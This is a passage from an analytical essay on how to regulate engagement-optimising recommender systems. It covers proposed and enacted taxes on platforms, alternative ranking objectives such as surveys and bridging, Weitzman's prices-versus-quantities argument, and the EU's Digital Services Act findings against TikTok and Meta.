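The platform will raise w only while the extra engagement is worth more than the extra tax. Germano and colleagues conclude that a higher tax leads to a lower w, and so to less misinformation and polarisation. The regulator only counts likes and shares, so it doesn't have to judge whether any post is true.

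The direction is right, but the model makes the response more abrupt than this suggests. Each person in it clicks on exactly one article. Total clicks are therefore fixed, and any extra engagement consists entirely of highlights. If N is the number of people, the platform's objective reduces to

N + (1 − t) × highlights(w).

As long as t is below 1, the platform still wants w as high as possible, and once t is above 1 it wants w at zero. The tax works as a switch. For a gradual response, raising w must also have some cost, and Germano and colleagues mention a plausible one: advertisers may dislike misinformation. Suppose a weight of w yields 100w/(1 + w) extra highlights and costs the platform 4w in lost advertising. Its best choice is then

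w = 5√(1 − t) − 1,

which is 4 without a tax, 3 at t = 0.36, 2 at t = 0.64 and zero at t = 0.96. Where a real platform lies between the switch and this smooth curve is an empirical matter, and a regulator would need some idea of it before choosing a rate.

A platform could also respond by personalising more, so that each side's ranking depends mainly on that side's own clicks. In the model, this raises engagement and polarisation but barely affects misinformation, and Germano and colleagues accept that regulators might have to control both settings. The tax would be pointless for sport or entertainment, because likes and shares draw readers towards the truth when people with unusual opinions are no keener to share than anyone else. Germano and colleagues therefore suggest higher rates for politics and health. Someone would then have to sort posts by topic, which is easier than sorting them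 by truth but brings back some of the work the tax was meant to avoid.

Germano and colleagues take their evidence from January 2018, when Facebook gave shares and reactions more weight. They used surveys of 26,558 Italians taken between June 2017 and June 2018. After the change, the share holding non-moderate political positions rose by about 5 percentage points more among people who used the internet to form political opinions than among others. The average share beforehand was 36 per cent. But the surveys had no question about Facebook itself, and Italy held a general election in March 2018, which may have had a different effect on people who follow politics online than on everyone else.

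The tax also targets a different harm from the one Russell fears. It corrects the harm done when a few keen sharers decide what everybody else sees. Nobody's preferences change in the model, and the platform does not plan to change them.

### Attention

Belgroun and colleagues would tax the attention that platforms capture. In their supply-and-demand model, the ideal tax per unit equals the full cost to society of capturing one more unit minus the platform's own cost, at the quantity that is best for society. They doubt that anyone can calculate this exactly, so they turn to a 2022 proposal by Carnovale and Ramirez that uses time spent. For each user i, who spends xᵢ minutes on the service, the platform pays

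0 if xᵢ is below a threshold x̄, and f(xᵢ − x̄) if it is above.

Carnovale and Ramirez base f on the revenue from additional time, because they see no good way to put a money value on damage to mental health. Belgroun and colleagues add a similar charge for notifications above some number per user.

The threshold makes this tax more effective than one on all revenue. In the click example, a narrow user clicks 80 per cent of the time and a broad user 50 per cent. If the government takes all the revenue from clicks above 50 per cent, a narrow user is worth no more than a broad one, and the recommender gains nothing from narrowing anybody. Any rate above about 63 per cent is enough. The regulator doesn't need to know which items change people. But the company pays just as much tax on a user who clicks 80 per cent of the time because the service has learned her tastes well.

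Carnovale and Ramirez expect that a platform might stop sending notifications to people close to the limit, or split its app in two so that each half stays under the limit. Even splitting the app could help if people stop when they have to change apps. A tax based on the number of advertisements shown could lead to a worse response. Belgroun and colleagues warn that platforms might then aim more advertisements at the people who click on them most.

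### Amplification, and the harm itself

Solferino (2026), in *Platform-Driven Hate Speech*, proposes taxing platforms for the amplification their algorithms give to hate speech. The model treats hate speech as an infection that spreaders pass to others at a rate that rises with the platform's "reactivity", meaning how strongly its algorithm amplifies hateful posts. Amplification brings in advertising revenue but has a cost that grows with its square, and the platform also pays a tax on each unit. The government sets the tax first, knowing how the platform will respond. It weighs the harm from spreaders and to victims against the economic distortion the tax causes, and counts the tax revenue as a benefit.

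With Solferino's parameters, an untaxed platform sets its reactivity at 0.43. The best tax is 0.122 per unit, which leads the platform to stop amplifying. Solferino reports that active spreaders then fall from 7.9 to 0.4 per cent of the population, and victims from 1.5 to 0.1 per cent.

These figures seem to overstate the tax's effect. Even without amplification, each spreader in the model recruits two others on average, so the infection persists. Solving the paper's steady-state equations with its own parameters shows spreaders falling by about a third, from 3.1 to 2.1 per cent. Solferino describes the tax as a price rather than a ban and suggests spending the proceeds on victim support and digital literacy, but a tax that reduces amplification to zero would raise no money.

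Reactivity is a setting inside the company's systems, so measuring it would require access to internal data. Solferino hopes the EU's Digital Services Act could help, because it gives approved researchers some access. Solferino also suggests substitutes for reactivity, such as the volume of hate speech a platform removes, but taxing removals would reward a company for removing less. Engagement with posts that users have flagged, another of the suggested substitutes, would be safer to tax, though organised groups could flag their opponents' posts to raise the platform's bill. Hate speech might also move to platforms that pay no tax.

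A direct tax on misinformation would charge the platform for each view of a false post, which would give it a reason to show fewer of them. But Germano and colleagues point out that somebody would have to classify content in real time, which is hard technically and politically. A cautious platform would probably also show fewer true posts that a classifier might mistake for false ones.

An exposure tax needs less labelling. An auditor draws a random sample of views, reviewers judge how many were of harmful content, and the platform pays for the estimated total. If 0.1 per cent of 10 billion views were harmful and the charge were one cent each, the platform would owe $100,000. Meta and YouTube have published sampled estimates for content that breaks their own rules. The platform could cut its bill by better moderation, different ranking or anything else that works, just as the factory owner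 could. If its own rules determined which content was taxed, it could also cut its bill by narrowing them, so an outside body would have to define harmful content. Reviewers can also identify only harm that is recognisable in a single view. If a year of innocent baking videos has narrowed Ruth's tastes, they would not count any of those views as harmful.

### The taxes that exist

Maryland enacted the first American state tax on digital advertising in 2021. According to the order in the Maryland Tax Court's *Peacock TV, LLC v. Comptroller of Maryland* (2026), it applies to companies with at least $100 million in worldwide revenue and at least $1 million from digital advertising in the state. The rate starts at 2.5 per cent and reaches 10 per cent for companies with worldwide revenue above $15 billion. Sites run by broadcasters and news organisations are exempt. ABC News' *Maryland tax court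 voids digital ad tax* (2026) reports that the state expected the tax to raise about $250 million a year to help pay for schools. By July 2026 the state had collected $535.5 million and spent none of it, according to MSLaw, a legal blog.

On 14 August 2026 the court ruled for Apple, Google and Peacock and ordered refunds. It found that the tax violated the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law that forbids states to tax electronic commerce if they don't tax similar business done by other means. Maryland has no statewide tax on billboards, print or broadcast advertising. The court also found that the tax violated the US Constitution, partly because the rates depend on worldwide revenue. In 2025 a federal appeals court had already struck down a clause that stopped companies from showing the tax as a separate charge on customers' bills. Bramwell (2026) reported in September, in *Maryland Fight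 for Digital Ad Tax is Not Over—Yet*, that Maryland is appealing against the August ruling.

The ruling makes a Pigouvian version of the tax harder for a state to write. PwC's *Maryland Tax Court finds digital advertising tax invalid* notes the court's remark that a uniform sales tax on all advertising might have fared better. But a tax that applies equally to billboards and feeds gives platforms no reason to change their feeds. The Act binds only states and cities, so Congress could still pass a Pigouvian tax.

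Chicago's Social Media Amusement Tax took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies pay 50 cents a month for each active user in the city beyond the first 100,000, so a platform with 1.1 million users would owe $500,000 a month. The city justifies the tax by saying that social media harms mental health, especially among young people (WTTW News, *Tech Group Sues Chicago Over First in the Nation Social Media Tax*). NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, sued in March, arguing that federal law overrides the tax and that the tax violates the US and Illinois constitutions (Bloomberg Government, *NetChoice Files First Case Over Chicago’s Social Media Tax*, 2026). In June the case was still at an early stage and the city was not yet counting the money in its budget, though the mayor wants it for mental health clinics and crisis teams (Beecher Local, *Social media platforms challenge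 Chicago tax; Pritzker confident in statewide plan*, 2026).

Other American proposals have made less progress. Illinois's governor has proposed a statewide version of the Chicago tax, and PwC's *Chicago's social media amusement tax faces legal challenge* (2026) reported in April that several states were considering similar measures. California's legislature defeated a bill to tax automated advertising sales earlier in 2026, according to CalTax's *Court strikes down Maryland's digital advertising tax* (2026). Abroad, Uganda introduced a social media tax in 2018, but it charged users, and Belgroun and colleagues say it was meant more to silence critics than to protect anyone.

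None of these taxes was designed to change what an algorithm optimises. Maryland's takes a share of revenue, so the ranking that was most profitable before the tax is still the most profitable after it. Chicago's comes closest in its stated purpose, but the company pays the same 50 cents for a user who opens an app once a month as for one who watches for six hours a day, so the tax gives it no reason to prefer the lighter user.

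### A rough price against no price

Every tax on a stand-in for harm also falls on harmless use. A tax on viewing time would fall on someone taking a long course on YouTube. A tax on sharing posts would have fallen on people who passed on practical advice early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Germano and colleagues give this as a case where sharing spread accurate information.

Supporters reply that the harm is now priced at zero, and that this is certainly wrong. Belgroun and colleagues point out that many countries tax carbon even though economists still disagree about what a tonne of it costs the world. They also cite James Williams, a writer on the ethics of attention, who compares waiting for proof of harm to asking whether an advancing army really has bullets.

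A small calculation shows how far the reply goes. Suppose half of all viewing is harmless and half does 20 cents of damage an hour, and that each cent of tax per hour removes 10 hours of each kind. The first hours to go are the ones people valued least. At a tax of t cents, the gain from less harm is 200t cents, the value of the lost viewing is 10t², and the net benefit is

200t − 10t².

With a tax of 2 cents, the gain is 360. The best rate is 10 cents, with a gain of 1,000. At 20 cents, the full damage of a harmful hour, there is no gain because the loss of harmless viewing cancels out the benefit. So a rough price can beat a price of zero, but only if the government sets it well below the damage done by the worst use.

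The calculation assumes that harmful viewing is as easy to discourage as harmless viewing, which may not be true if the harmful viewing is compulsive. If each cent of tax removed only 2 hours of harmful viewing but still removed 10 hours of harmless viewing, the best rate would fall to about 3 cents, and any rate above 7 cents would do more harm than good. The calculation also assumes that the company won't respond to the tax by doing something more harmful. A platform that responds to a tax on likes by personalising its feed could leave people more divided than before, in which case even a low rate might be worse than none.

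## The case for keeping the optimiser and giving it a better objective

Many people who build and study recommenders see little wrong with optimisation itself and blame the signal being optimised. They think clicks and minutes watched are poor evidence of what Ruth wants, and that engineers should look for better evidence. If engineers stopped ranking altogether, she would get the newest videos first, which is not much use in a catalogue of millions.

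Contributors to Lawfare who have worked in or studied large platforms add that a company has to look beyond engagement anyway if it wants its service to last. Someone can accept the theorem on incomplete objectives and still favour giving the optimiser a better one. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a co-author of the theorem, also wrote *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* with 20 others (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), which makes the case for better objectives.

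### Feeds without ranking

Companies have tested switching most of the ranking off. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collected the results after a workshop with staff from seven platforms. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months. Twitter had kept a group of users on date order since 2016, and they saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) argues that platforms rank by engagement because people with ranked feeds keep coming back.

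Spending less time on Facebook may be good for people, but showing posts in date order also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. The rankings it replaced used quality filters as well as predictions of engagement, so these experiments are stronger evidence for ranking in general than for ranking by engagement.

Other tests suggest that the filters can increase use in the long run, even if they reduce it at first. Facebook removed some quality terms, mainly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month, but less active after two years. YouTube lost 0.5 per cent of watch time three weeks after it demoted tabloid-style videos, but had more than recovered the loss by three months. Companies usually decide whether to launch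 a change after a test of one or two weeks, which would have misled them in both cases.

### The impulsive and the reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how engagement can mislead even a company that wants only to please its users. They compare the company to the host of a party. When a guest empties a bowl of crisps, the host takes this as a sign of enjoyment and refills it. That inference would probably be right for salad, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would move the crisps.

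In their model Ruth has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the video in front of her and, with probability p, goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. When the impulsive self doesn't go on to the next video, the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets a value v from each video while it is still interested, and it remains interested after each one with probability q. For each video she watches, she also gives up W, the value of whatever else she could have been doing.

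On average she wants 1/(1 − q) videos. After that she watches another p/(1 − p) that she doesn't want, because the impulsive self keeps going. So

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

value to Ruth = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and the company makes its videos steadily more moreish.

| Moreishness p | Videos watched | Value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
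| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Beyond 0.83 (exactly 5/6) she expects to lose by opening the app, so she stops opening it. The company would see her sessions lengthen month after month until she quit. It could also have reached the same session length, nine videos, by holding her interest for longer, with p at 0 and q at 8/9, and those nine would have been worth 9 to her instead of 1.

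Moreish videos can benefit her if they are also better videos. If v = 2 + p, her value rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 at p = 0.55. Engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.9, by which point her value has fallen to zero. The company therefore has to find out which kind of content it has. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying people after sessions of different lengths, checking whether many leave as soon as the app suggests a break, and counting how many open it at all.

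In their model, the real Ruth is her reflective self, and nothing she watches changes what that self values. The model explains how she can watch too much without her preferences changing.

### Steering the algorithm from the other side

If the algorithm learns from what Ruth does, she could try to teach it by behaving differently. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how far ahead a user has to plan for this to be worthwhile. In the model, the user's reflective self decides whether to start an item, and the impulsive self decides how long to continue. The user first commits to a strategy, and the algorithm then responds in the way that maximises the total time the user spends.

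One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Say that calm music is worth 10 to her per session and the singer 9, and that the singer holds her for twice as long. Most other users want the singer, so the algorithm offers the singer by default. If she goes along with it, she gets 9 each time. If she refuses once, she gets nothing now, but the algorithm recognises what kind of user she is and offers calm music from then on. With her own discount factor γ, refusing pays when

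10γ/(1 − γ) > 9/(1 − γ),

that is, when γ is above 0.9. Shirali expresses this as a horizon of 1/(1 − γ), here ten steps. A user who looks less far ahead gives in every time, and the algorithm ends up steering her. The closer the two items are in value, the further ahead she has to look.

A button for registering disinterest makes this easier, because she no longer has to give up the music to show it. If pressing the button lowers her payoff by 0.5, she can press it and still listen about half the time, which leaves her with a payoff of 4 in the first round instead of zero. The horizon she needs falls from ten steps to six.

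Buttons of this kind exist, but Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms only a few per cent of users use any ranking control other than following an account, though making controls more visible raised use as much as tenfold on one platform. Shirali also assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows their strategies, which makes steering look easier than it probably is.

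### Surveys

A company can ask users what they think instead of waiting for them to send a signal. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou does this. A viewer who has watched seven seconds or half of a video may see the question "Are you satisfied with this video?", with the options satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. The company shows the question on about 0.5 per cent of views, and fewer than 2 per cent of those questions are answered, so a million views yield fewer than a hundred answers. Li and colleagues keep a separate set of parameters for these answers so that the far more numerous clicks don't outweigh them, and use those parameters to shift the main ranking towards videos that people call satisfying.

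Most views have no survey answer attached, so the ranking relies on predicted answers. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they account for about 4 per cent of the variation. The answers also depend on the wording of the survey. People answer differently when asked whether a post makes *them* angry than when asked whether it would make *people* angry. Because so many people choose the top of a five-point scale, YouTube once offered options running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

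Even weak predictions can be useful. When Facebook added a predicted "worth your time" score to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent in a 15-day test. But such a survey records only how someone feels about one video just after watching part of it. It doesn't measure how they feel after an evening of videos, or how the videos affect people who aren't watching. Li and colleagues validated their survey by showing that satisfied viewers also engaged more. This is an awkward test, because the survey is meant to correct the flaws in engagement as a measure.

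### What users say they want

A stated preference is a person's answer to a question about what they want in future, such as whether they would like to see more of something. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how a feed built on such answers would differ from Twitter's. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, in random order and without being told which list it came from.

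Compared with date order, Twitter's engagement ranking chose tweets that were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). Readers also felt worse about the other side after reading them (0.17). They said they wanted the engagement-ranked tweets only slightly more than the recent ones (0.06), and among political tweets they preferred the recent ones (0.18).

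Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by scoring a yes as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1, and kept the top ten. The new list was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. The drawback is that it became milder by showing people less from their opponents, as they had in effect asked. It contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under engagement ranking.

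This part of the study was exploratory. There were only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so few may have been civil tweets from opponents. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

Meta now lets people state preferences in words. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system on Instagram and Facebook in which a language model turns someone's recent activity into a list of plain-language interests. A user can delete "Reality TV" and add "Painting", and the model's later guesses can't override the edit. When 393 users reviewed the interests shown to them, they rated about 88.5 per cent as accurate. The list gives control over topics but little else. Ruth could ask for fewer celebrity quarrels but not for her evening on the app to end at ten,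 and whatever she does with the painting videos goes back into the ordinary training data.

### Predicted long-term value

Another candidate objective is whether people are still using the service months later. Tonight's videos have to be ranked before that is known, so engineers search past data for early behaviour that predicts whether people will return, and optimise for that behaviour. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) treats such early outcomes as imperfect indicators and combines them into a running estimate of the final reward. The return visits to saved images in *Save, Revisit, Retain* are one such indicator.

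This is an improvement in the model of the two selves, where the reflective self decides whether to open the app. In practice, the impulsive self opens apps too. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) cites earlier findings that people may return out of habit or compulsion, or because they have no alternative. Unlike surveys of single videos, long-term value also has the disadvantage of giving later rewards more weight, which is why the optimiser gained from narrowing a user's tastes in the click example.

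### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking favours content that appeals across a divide. The usual way to compute it is "diverse approval", which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) explains as ranking items by how far groups that normally disagree both approve of them. Community Notes on X, where volunteers add context to posts, works like this. Its algorithm fits a model of roughly the form

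rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's slant × note's slant).

The last term absorbs the approval that a note gets merely for agreeing with its raters, and the algorithm publishes notes whose own helpfulness term is high. Suppose 80 raters lean left and 20 lean right. One note pleases 90 per cent of the left and 30 per cent of the right, and the other pleases 65 per cent of each. The first note wins a simple count by 78 to 65. Without the slant, the first note scores about 60, so the second wins.

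This method leaves out anything that doesn't lie along the main divide. A true claim that one side rejects will do badly, and so will a problem that matters only to a small minority.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested several such rankings on real feeds. For six months around the 2024 American election, a browser extension altered what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. One group got political posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Other groups got more constructive posts, constructive posts with toxic ones ranked lower, posts that defied party stereotypes, or extra news from reliable outlets.

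Together, the five rankings reduced hostility between party supporters by 0.027 standard deviations. Use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. People reported slightly worse experiences, mostly in the news and stereotype groups. The diverse-approval ranking alone had no significant effect on polarisation. The effects are small, but the extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and a platform-wide change would also affect what people post.

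### Values written into the ranking

Engineers can also score posts directly for something society cares about. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) turns a concept that social scientists already study, such as democratic attitudes, into a term in the ranking formula. *Alexandria* (2025) extends the method to 78 values. A language model scores each post for each value, and users of X choose which values to move up or down in their own feeds. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) uses a smaller set of basic values from cultural psychology, chosen because they involve trade-offs, so a user who wants more of one has to consider what she gives up.

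Letting users choose the values avoids having a company choose them for everyone, but it brings back the drawback in Milli's experiment, since people may choose values that hide their opponents' posts. The score also describes the post rather than its effect on readers, and a post that expresses compassion can still irritate them.

### Facebook's meaningful interactions

In January 2018 Facebook gave its News Feed an objective that sounded better than the old one. Mark Zuckerberg told product teams to stop focusing on relevant content and to help people have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, promised more posts from friends and family and more discussion in the comments. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. According to internal documents, Facebook also made the change because comments,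 likes and reshares had been falling and staff feared that people would eventually leave.

*What are you optimizing for?* (2021) divides aligning a recommender into three steps: naming a concept, finding a metric for it and using the metric to change the ranking. Facebook's concept was reasonable. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that its metric gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, with multipliers for how close the people were. Before multipliers, a photograph with 100 likes would earn 100 points, and a provocative post with 10 likes and 10 furious comments would earn 310.

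One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 per cent. The head of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that his company's most divisive material was the most successful. By summer 2018 many users were saying in Facebook's own surveys that their feeds had got worse. Time spent fell as predicted, and the number of daily users mostly improved.

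Some of the evidence is favourable. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal test in which the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent. A Facebook spokesman said that political divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Defenders of better objectives can also point out that Facebook reweighted the old signal more than it replaced it, since comments and reshares are engagement too. But a survey score or a bridging score would also give publishers a new target, and a test on a few users would not show how publishers will respond.

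### A better target is still a target

The strongest objection, which also applied to star ratings, is that a system can raise most of these signals by changing the people who give them. If Ruth finds documentaries satisfying in January and gossip satisfying in June, a model that learns from her latest answers, as Kuaishou's does, will predict her answers well in both months and record no error. Even a feed in date order isn't a neutral baseline, because recommendations influence whom people choose to follow, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge.

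The objection is weaker when values are scored from the text of a post, because changing Ruth does not change the score. But a company would normally combine such a score with predictions of what she will do. These rankings also aren't neutral about what people become. Stray and colleagues count a change in attitudes as success. Their participants had consented but didn't know which ranking they had, and they became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Training a system on those attitude surveys would reward it for changing people's minds.

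A company can replace a signal that has gone wrong. YouTube added watch time to clicks in 2012, and Facebook eventually scaled back parts of its 2018 formula. The theorem on incomplete objectives supports this kind of revision, provided that people revise faster than the system does damage. Facebook's surveys showed trouble in the summer of 2018, but the company waited until spring 2020 to remove a term that rewarded long chains of resharing, and then only for civic and health posts. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg would not accept a material loss of "meaningful" interactions. In August 2021 the company announced wider tests that gave less weight to comments and shares on political posts.

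Companies have objectives at several levels, which is part of the trouble. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between the weights in a ranking formula, the measures used to decide launches, and company-wide goals such as daily users and revenue. Engineers can revise the weights every week and still judge each revision by the same goals.

Revising the objective also can't correct a change that users have come to like, unless there is a standard of comparison that the ranking hasn't altered. A group of users kept on the old ranking partly provides one. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 and found no difference in general well-being between those with the new feed and a group held back from it for six months. According to Cunningham and colleagues, such changes to the feed seldom move broad attitudes by more than 0.05 standard deviations, so only very large surveys would detect the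 effects. If a survey did find that tastes had shifted, the company would still have to decide whether to satisfy users' earlier tastes or their later ones.

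## The case for legal rules and liability instead of a price

A tax lets a company go on doing harm as long as it pays. A legal rule forbids the harm, and liability makes the company compensate the people it has hurt. Most current law on addictive feeds takes one of these two forms, as would Russell's proposal of trials before release. The economic theory of when a limit works better than a tax supports rules less than one might expect.

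### When a limit does better than a tax

The American economist Martin Weitzman compared setting a price with ordering a quantity in his 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities*. The choice matters only when the government lacks some information. A government that knew everything could get the same result by taxing soot or by ordering the amount of soot that the right tax would produce.

Suppose a video app earns A − 10x cents an hour from a teenager who has already watched for x hours that day. A is either 40 or 60, with equal probability. The company knows which, but the government doesn't. Without regulation, the company keeps her watching for 4 or 6 hours. The government can either charge the company 20 cents an hour, which cuts her viewing to 2 or 4 hours, or set a limit of 3 hours.

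If every hour does 20 cents of harm, the tax is exactly right, because the company stops where another hour is worth 20 cents to it. The limit loses 5 cents a day, because it forbids a fourth hour worth an average of 25 cents when A is 60 and allows a third hour worth an average of only 15 cents when A is 40.

Now suppose that the first two hours are harmless and that the harm per hour then climbs steadily from zero, rising by 20 cents for each further hour she watches. The limit loses 1.7 cents a day and the tax 6.7, because under the tax she sometimes watches for 4 hours, where the harm is steep. In general,

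advantage of the tax = σ²(c − d) / 2c²,

where c is how fast the company's earnings per hour fall, d is how fast the harm per hour rises, and σ² is the variance of A. Here σ² is 100 and c is 10, so the tax is ahead by 5 cents when d = 0 and behind by 5 when d = 20. A limit therefore suits harms that get much worse past some point, as lost sleep may.

The formula has no term for uncertainty about the harm itself. If the government misjudges the harm by 10 cents in either direction, the mistake makes the tax and the limit worse by the same amount. This weakens the argument that regulators should use rules *because* nobody can measure the harm, since the same ignorance would lead them to set the limit in the wrong place.

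The economist Robert Stavins worked out an important exception in 1996. Suppose the app earns more when its videos are more compulsive, so that an hour does 30 cents of harm when A is 60 and 10 cents when A is 40. Three hours is then the right amount in both cases. The limit achieves this, while the tax allows the most viewing when each hour does the most harm. Engagement may well be like this, because whatever makes a feed hard to put down also makes it profitable.

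Most actual rules, however, apply to a specific feature or impose a duty rather than limit a quantity, so a regulator has to know something about how the harm is caused as well as the harm itself.

### Europe's duty to assess and reduce risk

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with this problem by making companies do the measuring. Article 34 requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year. These include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The platforms must consider how the design of their recommenders influences these risks (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Article 35 then requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks.

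To enforce these duties, the European Commission has to show that a company's assessment was inadequate or that its measures don't do enough. It doesn't have to put a money value on the harm or prove that the app made a particular person ill. It can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, so the maximum for Meta, with revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, would be about $12 billion. The fine depends on the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach, so unlike a Pigouvian tax, it isn't set to equal the damage.

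### Autoplay at Meta and rabbit holes at TikTok

In February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, adapt the recommender and introduce effective breaks, including at night. TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless".

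The European Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram on 10 July. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) says that users can easily dismiss the time-management tools, including those that Meta switches on for teenagers, and that the parental controls work only for parents with enough technical skill and time. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks, and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". It relied on internal documents, published research and interviews with experts on subjects including behavioural addiction. Meta can examine the file and reply in writing before any final decision. A post on the legal site Verfassungsblog, *Press-Release Governance* (2026), argues that the decision has a "contestable legal basis" and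 is easier to understand as strategy and symbolism.

The case closest to preference change came on 6 November. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission objected to the feed's "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, and deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. An official said the team had enough information without seeing the exact algorithm.

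An auditor who sampled single views to set a tax would find nothing wrong with a video about what someone eats in a day. The Commission's complaint is about the sequence of videos, which it could investigate because it was judging a design and didn't have to price each view.

TikTok had recognised the danger in its 2025 risk report, under the name "Concentrated Content", but Isola shows that the report does little to measure it. TikTok rated only the broad category of "Online Engagement Risks", as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. It supported the lower rating partly with counts of removed videos about self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard, a "dispersion" model that avoids showing similar videos in a row, acts on videos that TikTok doesn't remove, so those counts don't measure whether it works.

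A comparison of users with and without dispersion would be far better evidence, and TikTok seems to have been able to make one. According to a Bloomberg report on an internal review, cited by Martin, TikTok kept about 10 per cent of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death alone cannot establish whether the safeguard would have protected him, but it shows why people may object to experiments that would measure the harm.

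The Commission also found TikTok's user controls too weak. Pressing "not interested" may not change the feed, because the algorithm prioritises viewing time. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they prefer, stop using viewing time as a signal, improve its controls and test the algorithm regularly (The Brussels Times, *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed*, 2026).

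The Commission, as regulator, is asking a company to change what its system optimises. In the weighted sum that ranks Ruth's videos, this would set the weight on minutes watched to zero and raise the weights on her stated wishes. The request resembles the case for a better objective and has the same weakness, because a system can also change what people say they want.

All these findings are still preliminary. The July findings came 26 months after the Commission opened its case against Meta in May 2024, while some of the recommenders described earlier retrain every day. Franck and Peitz (2026) argue in *Recommendation Power* that controls applied after the event face a general difficulty, because ranking involves continuous design choices and users often cannot tell what made an item prominent. They also describe an "inferential gap" between a design choice and the objective behind it. For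 example, a long video may top Ruth's page because the company wants her to keep watching or because people like her said they enjoyed it.

### The next European rules

For minors, the Commission wants to replace part of this case-by-case work with fixed rules. In its July 2025 guidelines, it already tells platforms not to base recommenders on implicit engagement signals, such as viewing time, unless this is in the child's best interests. KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, notes that the guidelines give priority to explicit signals, such as survey answers and chosen topics.

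The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would make some of this binding. According to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026), Article 9 would forbid social media and video platforms to operate in ways "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive use by minors. The article lists autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications meant to pull minors back, and rewards that minors lose if they stay away. Other duties would extend to AI companions and general chatbots, and providers would have to apply the safeguards to everyone they had not established to be over 18.

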